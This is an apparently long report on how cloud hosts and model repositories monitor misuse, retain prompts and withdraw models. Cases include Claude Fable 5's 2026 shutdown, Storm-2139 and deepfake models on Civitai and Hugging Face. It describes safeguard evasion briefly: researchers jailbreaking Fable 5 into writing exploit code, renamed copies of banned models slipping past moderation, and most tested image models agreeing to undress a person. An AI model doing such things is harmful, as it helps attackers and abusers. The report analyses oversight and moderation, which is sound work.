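Suppose an employee of an accounting firm asks the firm's AI assistant, which runs on an OpenAI model in Microsoft Foundry, for help breaking into a competitor's server. The content filter may block the request immediately. Either way, the classifiers' results count towards the firm's abuse score.

A single request may lead to nothing more, but if the firm's employee keeps rewording it, the score rises and Microsoft may select some of the exchanges for review. A second AI model checks them, and a Microsoft employee may read them if the result is unclear, but OpenAI never sees them. Microsoft then emails the firm, which can explain what happened and stop its employee.

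Now suppose the assistant uses Claude Fable 5.2 on Amazon Bedrock. The firm can use the model only if it has changed its settings to allow review by AWS. Anthropic's safety classifiers still check the request as it arrives, and AWS stores the exchange whether or not anything flags it. AWS's software can later compare it with the firm's other requests from up to 30 days. If a classifier flags the exchange, an AWS employee may read it, and AWS may email the firm. Anthropic doesn't see the text. If the firm used the same model through Foundry, Anthropic would do the reviewing.

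In each case, the cloud company deals with the firm and may not know which employee typed the request. The firm can find out only if its own records connect requests to people. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* recommends that customers keep at least the last 30 days of logs, and Anthropic gives the same advice for Foundry. Many customers who want the host to store nothing may still need to store a lot of data themselves.

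### The dispute over Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's Covered Models policy took effect on June 9, 2026, when the company launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The policy's 30-day retention rule mainly affected businesses with zero data retention, which could keep that arrangement only for older models. It changed little for users of Claude's consumer apps, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

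AWS required customers to turn on a setting called provider_data_share before they could use Fable 5 on Bedrock, and explained that Anthropic required 30-day storage and human review. Near the end of its launch post, AWS warned that customers' data would leave its "data and security boundary". Prompts and outputs had stayed inside that boundary with every earlier model on Bedrock, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*.

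Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at the firm Securosis, argued that AWS had destroyed the main reason to use Bedrock, which companies had valued as a neutral place between themselves and the developers. Farris wrote that if Anthropic received the prompts anyway, using Bedrock was the same as buying from Anthropic directly, with fewer features. Securosis recognized that the requirement came from Anthropic, not AWS.

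Some objections were legal. Anthropic would become another company handling the customer's data, so regulated businesses would have to revise contracts and privacy records. A Reddit user with health data pointed out that US law required a special agreement before sharing patient information, and their organization had signed one with AWS but not with Anthropic. A German user expected the terms to be a "deal breaker" for many European companies.

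Farris was also concerned about the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. This objection is weaker than the others because AWS is also an American company, so the data was already exposed to such demands. Sending it to Anthropic added a second company that could receive one.

Customers also complained about the lack of notice. AWS released the data-sharing setting at the same time as the models. A company could block it for all its staff, but AWS put the instructions in a part of its documentation that few people were likely to see. The new service also recorded changes under a different name in AWS's activity logs, so security software monitoring ordinary Bedrock events could miss someone turning on data sharing. AWS later advised customers to keep Fable 5 in projects separate from their other work.

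TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) describes reports that Microsoft limited its employees' access to Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the 30-day retention rule, even though it offered the model to its own customers. The article adds that Anthropic could keep content flagged as a violation for up to two years, so a company worried about confidential code could not treat 30 days as a firm maximum.

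The shutdown of both models on June 12 interrupted the argument. AWS had changed the terms by the time Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the end of August. Customers now had to permit review by AWS, inside AWS's own boundary, but no longer had to share anything with Anthropic. The old setting still exists, but AWS calls it "legacy" and says turning it on does not send text to any developer. Customers who already have it on can keep using the Fable models, although AWS recommends switching to the newer setting because its name matches what happens.

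This answered Farris's complaint about neutrality, but it did not help customers whose rules forbade AWS from storing the text or who had a duty not to let outsiders read it.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On September 1, Anthropic announced a further change, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers keep the monitored prompts and outputs in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems scan a moving window of recent traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen a customer's login details. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic needs to read the text.

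According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, more than 100 customers, including a group representing security chiefs at the largest US banks, helped design Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Many told Anthropic that outsiders could not review their data because they handled privileged legal documents, drug-safety reports or other restricted information. These customers already had employees with permission to read it. Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company for storage.

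Anthropic was not alone in changing its approach. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August.

Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. This is hard to reconcile with its argument that effective detection requires storing data. For several months, some of the largest users of its most capable public models could have no stored record for the monitoring software to search. Anthropic evidently considered the risk acceptable for customers it had vetted. It limited the exception to internal business applications, kept its immediate safety checks running, and reserved the right to withdraw the exception in response to misuse.

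In late November 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) described this option as a public beta for eligible organizations, available on Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's own platform. Support for Microsoft Foundry was still "coming soon". On Bedrock, and for the Claude models that Google manages, the cloud company operates the monitoring and the data stays in its environment.

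When the software finds a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case", which the customer can collect from its storage or import into its security software. The case contains no prompts or responses, so someone at the customer's company must look up the original exchange to decide whether the alert is real.

The standard 30-day rule still applies to Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic added the model to the Covered Models list on November 9, and AWS requires customers to permit its review before they can use it. Eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with zero data retention for a limited time while they move to EFS. AWS had set December 31, 2026 as the end of that period for Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock. A Foundry customer without such an exception whose existing Azure subscription has zero data retention must use a separate subscription for Fable 5.2.

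### Does storing prompts justify the loss of privacy?

A host that checks each request separately could miss misuse spread across many requests. Anthropic's September threat report described an operation against about 50 organizations, in which an AI agent gave parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen login details from one session to the next. Each step might have looked like routine technical work. Software that could search several weeks of activity would have a better chance of connecting the steps.

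The example shows that such attacks happen, but not how many of them 30 days of storage would catch. In its announcement of EFS, Anthropic referred to "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse but did not say how many cases it found only because it had kept the text. Comparing customers with and without retention would be more useful, although the two groups probably differ in other ways.

A company's prompts may contain source code, medical records or unannounced deals, and agents can send far more of this material than an employee would type. Storing it can attract hackers or legal demands, even if nobody at the host misuses it. Anthropic says that its staff cannot read retained conversations by default, only a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records every access. These measures make it harder for an employee to snoop, but they do not remove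 the risk of a court order, and customers with strict confidentiality duties may be unable to let any outsider read their data.

EFS deals with much of the privacy problem by giving the customer control of the text. But as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, a regulated firm's security team now has to staff the alert queue. If most alerts are false, as in the numerical example, a small team could start to ignore them.

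The arrangement works best when the customer is the victim. A bank, for example, has strong reason to investigate an employee who is attacking other companies, or a thief who has taken over its account. But if the customer's managers are behind the misuse, the alerts go to them. Anthropic therefore depends heavily on choosing trustworthy customers and on safety classifiers that act on requests as they arrive.

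It is also unclear how well EFS can detect an attack spread over several companies' accounts, which was one of the situations Anthropic cited to justify keeping data. Anthropic says the system allows monitoring "across time and accounts", but it does not explain how the software would compare customers whose records are stored separately under different keys.

For most customers, storing only flagged traffic for a short period seems easier to defend than storing everything. AWS already does this with OpenAI's closed models. But reviewers then cannot go back to earlier requests that looked harmless, so the case for storing everything is strongest for models that can carry out long cyberattacks. Anthropic's policy is roughly consistent with this, since it leaves out older Claude models.

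### Stolen accounts and Storm-2139

Checking customers' identities does not help much when someone else is using their accounts. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. According to its complaint, Microsoft discovered in July 2024 that someone was using customers' API keys, the secret codes that give software access to an account, to generate content that broke its rules. It later learned that the keys had been stolen.

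Microsoft calls the group behind the scheme Storm-2139. In February 2025 it named four alleged members, who lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft said the group had collected login details exposed on public sites, used them to reach AI services, and sold access to others with instructions for making harmful material, including non-consensual intimate images of celebrities. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation.

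The case shows why a flag on an account does not prove that the customer did anything wrong. Emailing the customer can be very useful because the company may not know its key was stolen. Once told, it can cancel the key and issue a new one. Suspending the account immediately would also stop the thief, but it would shut down the customer's own service.

The host may be able to detect some stolen keys without reading any prompts. A sudden increase in traffic, or requests from an unfamiliar country, can suggest that someone other than the customer is using a key. A careful thief could keep both close to normal, and the text might then be the only clue. Anthropic gives stolen credentials as one reason for its retention rule, and EFS specifically looks for them.

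### Routers and smaller hosts

Routers and smaller hosts publish less about abuse monitoring than about privacy. OpenRouter's screening for CSAM is the clearest example of a router checking everyone's requests. OpenRouter stores few prompts, so it has little text to search later for patterns of other misuse. It could still watch for unusual traffic or payments.

A host that sells sealed computing has even less information for detecting misuse. At Tinfoil, no employee can review a suspicious conversation. The company could place an automatic filter inside the sealed system, but it would have to rely on the filter's results without human review or change the privacy promise that attracts its customers.

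Routing can also make monitoring harder for the large hosts. If a router sends part of a customer's work to Amazon and part to Google, each company sees only some of the requests. A task that would look suspicious as a whole may look harmless to both. The router handles all the requests, but under OpenRouter's usual settings it doesn't store them.

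## How is a model withdrawn, and who can order it?

When a host finds misuse or receives a complaint, it can do anything from blocking one request to deleting a model's files. The model's developer, a person the model has harmed, a payment company or a government may press the host to act. Between 2022 and 2026, public criticism, payment processors and the US government each caused a prominent withdrawal, with very different results.

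### From one blocked request to deleted files

Blocking a request affects one exchange and leaves the customer's account open. On Bedrock, for example, an older model answers when a classifier flags a prompt sent to Claude Fable 5. At launch, AWS said that if this happened partway through a conversation, the customer would pay Fable 5's price for the earlier tokens and the older model's price for the rest.

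Suspending a customer stops all of that customer's requests without affecting anyone else. A host can also restrict a model while keeping it available, by adding a warning, making users ask for permission, or disabling an online demo but leaving the files up.

Delisting removes a model from the catalogue, and a host can do it gradually. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) show that on May 28 the company gave customers about seven weeks to stop using two preview image models. In an emergency, a host can immediately refuse all requests to a model. Deleting the files goes further because it leaves the host with no copy to run or offer for download.

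| Step | What it stops | Who can trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Block a request | One answer | The host or developer, usually through an automatic filter |
| Suspend a customer | One account's use of the service | The host, or the developer if it runs the model; a complaint or government order may prompt it |
| Restrict a model | Use by some people or routes | The host or developer; a complaint or government order may prompt it |
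| Delist a model | Use through that host | The host or developer; a complainant, payment company or government may press for it |
| Delete the files | New downloads from that site | The host or uploader; a complainant, payment company or government may press for it |

Complainants and payment companies cannot switch a model off themselves, so they have to persuade the host. A payment company has more leverage because the host may depend on it to collect money. A government can issue a binding order, but the host or the developer still has to carry it out.

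### GPT-4chan and the missing policy

Hugging Face had almost no rules for models when Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan in 2022. Its terms of service from May 2021 banned misleading or unlawful content and let the company remove anything "at our sole discretion" if it had a concern. Staff could therefore remove the model, but they had no published test for deciding whether to do so.

They worked out a response in public, on the model's discussion page. Gorwa and Veale quote a comment there from a graduate student who had tried the demo four times, using harmless tweets as prompts. One reply was a single racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews. Several well-known researchers argued that Kilcher had acted unethically by letting the model interact with 4chan's users.

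Clément Delangue, the chief executive, called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but at first offered to keep the model up with restrictions, saying the company was still working on its ethical review process. Staff later blocked access completely.

An anonymous user objected that "a model is a tool". GPT-4chan could have helped researchers build software to detect hate speech, for example, and a host cannot know in advance how each person will use a model they download. This is a serious argument against removing general-purpose models, but it was weaker here because Kilcher had already misused GPT-4chan by flooding a forum with its posts.

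Hugging Face's August 2022 content policy still set no standards for models and only invited public discussion of them. In June 2023 the company replaced it with one set of rules for models, datasets and comments. Staff would now consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. The new rules restricted content that promotes discrimination or hate speech, and would probably have covered GPT-4chan.

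Gorwa and Veale distinguish three grounds on which a host could act: what the developer intended, what people have done with the model, and what they are likely to do with it. Intent is the easiest to check, because staff can read the model's title and description. They need evidence from outside the site to learn about actual misuse, and they have to forecast likely misuse. A host that relies mainly on titles and descriptions is easy to fool, as users of Civitai soon showed.

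### The Civitai ban and the copies on Hugging Face

Civitai hosts image-generation models. Many are LoRAs, small files that adjust a larger model, for instance to reproduce a particular person's face. In May 2025 Civitai announced that it would ban models designed to recreate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes the ban to payment processors, which did not want to be associated with non-consensual pornography.

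Pressure from payment processors led Civitai to change its policy. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that the site then deleted at least 50,000 such models. The processors did not have to prove in court that any particular model was illegal. Payment pressure can therefore remove a model meant for political satire along with one meant for abuse.

Civitai had promised uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed their models. Users had already begun using Discord, a chat service, to organize an archive when Civitai first hinted at policy changes earlier that month. They downloaded the models and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face. Some shared a program that transferred models in batches, so users didn't have to copy thousands of files by hand.

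404 Media found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, about a tenth of those Civitai had removed. The true number may have been higher, because the archivists were still adding models when the article appeared.

The uploaders gave the copies generic names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name on Hugging Face would not find them. People who wanted the models used a separate website built by the archivists. Entering a model's old name, former Civitai address or hash there brought up sample images and a link to the Hugging Face copy.

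A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. Two identical files have the same hash, whatever their names. Civitai already calculated a hash for every model it hosted, so in principle it could have given Hugging Face the hashes of banned models to check new uploads against. This would have caught exact copies, but changing even one character of a file produces a different hash, so an uploader could easily have avoided the check.

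Hugging Face would also have had to decide whether the models broke its own rules. It banned sexual content created without consent, but 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly prohibited a model of a real person. Such a model produces sexual images only if someone asks for them, and two of the copied models depicted Vladimir Putin, whom users might want to mock. Most of the others depicted female celebrities, and they came from a site whose users had made non-consensual pornography with such models, which is good evidence that the copies were likely to be misused. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about its plans.

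### What Hugging Face offers uploaders and victims

Hugging Face's current content policy is dated April 10, 2025, and ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, had recorded no change to it as of October 21, 2026. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* lists several grounds for removal that matter to victims: sexual content involving minors, non-consensual sexual content, private information published without permission, and intellectual property violations.

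Clear violations are "subject to immediate action" under the policy. Hugging Face can ask the uploader to change the model, lower its ranking, label it "Not for All Audiences", restrict interactions with it, or remove it. It can also suspend or close the uploader's account. The request for changes is similar to what Delangue offered Kilcher in 2022, but staff can now point to written rules.

Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* also explains the reasoning behind the rules. It puts consent at the centre, including consent to how the site's content represents "people's identities and expressions". A woman who finds a model of her face could reasonably argue that this covers her, even if the model's page contains no sexual images. She would have a stronger case if the policy mentioned such models explicitly.

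To report a model, a user opens a menu on its page, chooses a reason (ethical, legal, not working or other) and writes a description. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that this opens a public discussion. Other users can then add evidence and see how the uploader responds. For someone depicted in sexual images, however, a public complaint may attract the people she wants to keep away. The report also counts as community content, so it must follow the content policy.

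Copyright owners have a more formal route. They can email a takedown notice to a dedicated address, and the uploader can respond with a counter-notification. If the counter-notification meets the legal requirements, Hugging Face informs the copyright owner, who has 14 US business days to take legal action. This route may not help a person whose face appears in a model, because she may not own the copyright in any of the photographs used to train it.

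An uploader who disagrees with a moderation decision can complain to Hugging Face by email. Hugging Face's policy also recognizes that uploaders who are unsatisfied with the reply have a right under the EU's Digital Services Act to go to a certified out-of-court dispute body, and the company promises to take part in good faith.

These appeal rights are more generous than the company's terms of service, which still let it remove content at its sole discretion. The policy also allows moderation beyond the listed categories, and ConductAtlas notes that this clause sets no notice period or deadline for an appeal. A business that loads a model directly from Hugging Face could therefore lose access to it without warning. The business could protect itself by keeping its own copy, but copies also let people keep using a model that Hugging Face removed for good reason.

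### The June 2026 export-control order

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had launched three days earlier. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) described this as apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was selling Fable 5. They had got around the model's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to a *Wall Street Journal* account cited in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the findings. Amazon could presumably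 have delisted the model from Bedrock, but customers could still have bought it elsewhere. Going to the government led to its withdrawal from every host.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the White House had first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei had declined. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and blamed it on a misunderstanding. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration code. If so, after Fable 5 was withdrawn, attackers could still get almost all the same help from other models already on sale. But officials had to decide before Anthropic had finished those tests.

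The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. *The Weekly Inference*, published by the law firm Steptoe, explains that US law treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export to that person's country, even if the person is in the United States. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

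### How the clouds carried it out

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its statement, reproduced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026). To suspend access on Bedrock, Anthropic needed AWS's help, because AWS runs Claude on machines that Anthropic cannot enter. Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access "for all users in all regions". AWS posted a public notice at 9:26 p.m., about four hours after the order arrived, according to Pingoru's outage log, *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026).

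Simon Willison, a programmer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute through Anthropic's own service. The model answered just before 9:58 p.m. and returned an error at 9:59. Older Claude models kept working on Anthropic's service and Bedrock.

Google and Microsoft left less of a public record. Google Cloud's release notes list Fable 5's arrival on June 9 but not its withdrawal, although they list other changes up to June 30. Anthropic operates Claude itself in Microsoft Foundry, so it could probably disable the models without Microsoft's help. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, suspended Fable 5 throughout its coding assistant, Copilot, on June 12 and apologized for the disruption (GitHub, 2026). Microsoft made Claude generally available in Foundry on June 29, while the dispute over the two newest models continued (Virtualization Review, *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from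 Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry*, 2026).

The shutdown also affected companies that built products on Fable 5 or passed requests to it. The web company Vercel suspended the model for all users of its router, AI Gateway. Vercel wrote in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know "if or when" access would return. At GitLab, a site where programmers store and manage code, users who picked Fable 5 in the chat assistant got errors until engineers removed the model from the product. According to GitLab's *Duo* (2026), users could select another model by hand. A customer could avoid such failures by setting its software to switch automatically to a substitute it had tested.

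On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. On June 30, it lifted the controls on both models, which it had imposed 18 days earlier, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 on its own services on July 1. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless coding requests more often.

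Bedrock customers could use Fable 5 again on July 1, by at least some routes. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, found the model listed in five AWS regions, up from two before the suspension. Requests routed within the United States worked, but two other ways of calling the model, both of which AWS had used as examples in its launch post, returned errors. Google Cloud and Foundry customers regained access soon after July 1, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

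The dispute also exposed the lack of any agreed threshold for withdrawing a model because someone has got past its safeguards. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposal would score each jailbreak on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
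- how easily others could discover it

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first point of this scheme. The June outline did not set a score at which a developer or host should withdraw a model, so two companies could agree on how severe a jailbreak is and still disagree about whether to withdraw the model.

### Why deleted models stay in use

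Fable 5 stopped working within hours because it ran only on computers that Anthropic or a cloud company controlled. Once those companies refused requests, customers had no copy of the model to run themselves. Their software still contained the model's name and address, but could no longer use them to get answers.

Downloaded weights keep working after a host deletes the original, as with GPT-4chan. If Anthropic had released Fable 5's weights on June 9, anyone who downloaded them in the next three days could have kept using the model after the order and uploaded it elsewhere under another name. The government could have prohibited further distribution, but it would have had to find and pursue the people who already had copies.

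Removing a harmful file can still protect people who have not yet downloaded it. Hugging Face's removal of the infected model that Ali and Case had reported did not help anyone who had already loaded it, but it stopped others from downloading it there. Quick removal therefore matters more for downloadable models than for hosted ones, which a company can still switch off months later.

Removal also makes a model harder to find and use. After the Civitai ban, someone looking for a banned model had to know about the archivists' website, and a casual user might give up. Fewer casual users may mean fewer abusive images of a victim, even though the most committed users keep their copies. This effect is hard to measure because hosts cannot track what people do with files on their own computers.

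Announcing a model's withdrawal in advance can undo much of the benefit of withdrawing it. Civitai's grace period gave uploaders time to save their work, which seems fair to those who had broken no rule when they posted it. But it also gave archivists time to copy models of people who had never agreed to appear in them. When a model poses a serious risk to others, a host can disable downloads first and then hear the uploader's appeal. The host can restore the files if the decision was wrong, but it cannot recall copies made during a grace period.

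## How well do open repositories enforce their own rules?

Hugging Face and Civitai have rules against sexual images of real people who have not consented, and Hugging Face also bans models designed for cyberattacks. Anyone can browse these sites, and outside researchers have found thousands of models and tools there that seem to break the rules or exploit gaps in them, often through an ordinary search. Because outsiders rarely see what staff have already removed, these studies cannot measure what share of harmful uploads moderators caught.

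### Models of real people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted models of real people on Civitai up to December 2024, about five months before the site banned such models. They found 34,439 that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Uploaders added almost 2,400 of these models in December 2024 alone.

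The researchers looked up the people depicted in the 100 most downloaded models. Ninety-seven models depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Most of the subjects worked in film, television or music, but 14 were adult performers and 13 were known from sites such as Instagram and TikTok. Uploaders used the word "celebrity" loosely, and one model depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. According to online guides, making a model takes as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer, so someone could easily make one of a classmate or colleague.

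It is harder to tell how many of the models were for making sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" but fewer than 1% "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). Hawkins and colleagues suspect that some uploaders hid their models' purpose to stay within the site's terms. The researchers did not generate images, for ethical reasons, so they could not check what the models produce.

They also compared the two sites by taking the more widely used models from two popular families of open image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, and reading each model's name and description to see whether it was meant to depict a real person.

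| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Models examined | 5,158 | 10,191 |
| Models of real people | 197 (3.8%) | 1,884 (18.5%) |
| Downloads of those models | About 78,000 a month | About 1.5 million in total |

Part of the gap may come from the sampling. On Civitai the researchers included only LoRAs, which people mostly use for this purpose, while on Hugging Face they included other kinds of model. The download figures cover different periods, so they can't be compared directly. Across both sites, 96% of the models of real people depicted women.

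Civitai's rules at the time barred sexual depictions of real people but did not clearly bar models that could produce them, so an uploader could comply by keeping the sample images non-sexual. Hugging Face's rules looked stricter, and Hawkins and colleagues read them as prohibiting anything published without the explicit consent of the people represented. No model page they examined mentioned consent, so they concluded that all 197 models probably broke the rule. But 404 Media had found no explicit ban on such models.

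Hugging Face's staff had sometimes read the rules more broadly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the company took down several models that imitated the Chinese president singing. A co-founder removed one of them, citing as one reason that impersonation without consent was against Hugging Face's terms. The site still hosted models that imitated Joe Biden in essentially the same way. If staff had applied the co-founder's reading to everyone, they would have had to remove the celebrity models too.

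Repositories could focus enforcement on their most active uploaders. One Civitai user had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had uploaded only one each. Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning the most active accounts and requiring evidence of consent before a model of a real person goes online.

Civitai apparently enforced its rules on content involving children much more strictly. The researchers found no models designed to produce photorealistic images of minors, though their search of names and tags may have missed some. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimized for CSAM and removing about five to ten models a month. The contrast suggests that the site could enforce a rule when it looked for violations itself.

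### What happens after someone reports a model

Hugging Face was still hosting copies of banned Civitai models in July 2025, more than a week after 404 Media reported that users had uploaded them. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models on the site explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities. One used a teenage-looking likeness of an actress and had been on the site for almost five months.

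Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, replied that the team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines". She asked the journalists to report such content through the site or by email. She did not answer when they asked whether the company searched for violations itself or waited for others to find them.

Transformer sent Hugging Face links to every model in its article. Hugging Face removed only some of them and did not ban the most active uploaders. Transformer then found many more models from the same accounts, which Hugging Face staff could have found by checking the uploaders' other files.

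Eleven months later, most of those uploaders still seemed to have accounts, though some or all of their content was gone, including the model of the teenage-looking actress, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. Reports evidently lead to removals, but these can be slow and incomplete. This record comes from journalists, and a company has more reason to answer their complaints than a stranger's. Nobody outside Hugging Face knows how quickly it handles an ordinary victim's report. A victim also has to know that the model exists, which was less likely because many copies had generic names.

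### Where sexual video models come from

In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined whether sexual video depends on a few models and websites. They identified ten families of open-weight video models, each with more than 10,000 downloads in a month on Hugging Face. They counted search results for each family on six Reddit forums, on Civitai, and on a site that archives Civitai material to get around moderation.

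In the three sexual Reddit forums, two model families, Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion and Alibaba's Wan 2.x, accounted for 46% and 40% of the search results. In three general forums about AI images and video, their shares were 24% and 16%. On Civitai and the archive, Wan had 62% of the results for sexual models and 41% of the rest.

On Civitai, Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual videos from these families, but also for 91% of the non-sexual ones, so its lead there mostly reflects its general popularity. The counts are also rough. A Reddit post complaining about a model adds as much to its total as a post containing a video. Kamachee and colleagues also used sexual content in general as a proxy for non-consensual content, although much of it may not depict real people.

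Still, if most of this activity passes through a few models and sites, a handful of companies can influence it. Kamachee and colleagues name Civitai as by far the most prominent distributor of models specialized for sexual content. A rule on Civitai would reach far more people than the same rule on a little-known site, although the archive shows that some users will follow the models to other sites.

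Developers can also make a repository's job easier. Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on web images that included pornography, then filtered adult content out of the data for version 2.0. On Civitai, the researchers found 37,075 sexual models based on the 1.x versions and 186 based on the 2.x versions. These counts exaggerate the effect of filtering, because people made far fewer models of any kind from 2.x. But the rate was still much lower for 2.x, with 20 sexual models for every 100 non-sexual ones, compared with 49 for 1.x. The filtering may also have made 2.x less popular.

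In January 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for terms that people often use to signal abusive models, and got more than 26,000 results. This is weak evidence of rule-breaking, because one of the terms was "realistic", and the researchers caution that a word in a model's name is not a clear sign of its purpose. A moderator could use the results to decide which pages to check first.

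### Spaces that undress people in photographs

A user can give an image-editing model a photograph of a person and describe the change. The model does not need training on that particular person, so a ban on models of real people does not cover it. Visitors can use such models for free in Hugging Face's Spaces, which the company can control more easily than downloaded files.

In *Unmoderated by Design*, written for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) studied Hugging Face Spaces. They first tested nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant on June 25, 2026. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and a short, plain request to undress her. Seven of the nine complied.

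The researchers did not try to trick the models, so a more persistent user might have succeeded with the other two. But nine leading models cannot represent the 1.5 million Spaces on the site. Press coverage described the test as one of nine Spaces or tools, but the nine in the report are the models behind them.

In the second test, the researchers looked for safeguards that creators had added around the models in their Spaces. They collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories, then had a language model, GLM-5.2, read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% showed evidence of checking the output, and none checked the user's text or picture. The report does not give the number of image and video Spaces, but a senator's letter to Hugging Face, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), gives it as nearly 500, which would make about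 15 with an output check.

Most of those used SafetyChecker, a program from Stable Diffusion that lets creators add a basic check without building their own. It examines each new image before the visitor sees it and returns an error if the image looks sexually explicit.

GLM-5.2 may have misread some of the code. It also could not detect safeguards outside the code, such as refusals the model learned during training or a filter at an outside service that the Space calls. But the first test suggests that the leading editing models do not refuse often enough to make up for the missing checks.

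### What visitors asked for

Bouchaud and Semenzin also studied how people use such tools. Hugging Face does not publish visitors' requests, so the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces and recorded submissions for a week. Visitors always got an error message instead of an image. After duplicates were removed, 1,081 submissions in 33 languages remained. Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, sorted them, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

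The report gives its results as percentages of several different totals. The approximate numbers below follow from them.

| Kind of request | Share in the report | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all submissions | 789 |
| Undressing or sexualizing a person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Women among those people | 95% | 622 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

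Recognizable people appeared in only 3.6% of requests. Most submissions involved apparently ordinary people, although the researchers could not tell how many of the pictures were of real people rather than AI-generated.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. This is plausible for Spaces that openly offer to undress people, but less certain for image editing in general. A new, unknown Space may attract people whose requests have failed elsewhere. The error message could also have led visitors to reword a request and try again. To protect privacy, the researchers did not record accounts or internet addresses, so they could not tell whether ten submissions came from ten people or one. The share of visitors who wanted sexual images may therefore be quite different from the share of requests.

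Even with these doubts, the result makes it hard to treat undressing as a rare misuse of these tools. Even someone who only wanted to test the study's safeguards would not have known that a study was under way. The Spaces looked like working tools, and their instructions told users not to submit personal information or content they had no rights to.

Hugging Face's staff could have found undressing tools on the site without a study. Bouchaud and Semenzin found them with a simple search for demos tagged as unsuitable for work. They also found posts on the site that compared commercial undressing services by price and by how well each preserved the person's face.

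### Can Hugging Face filter every Space?

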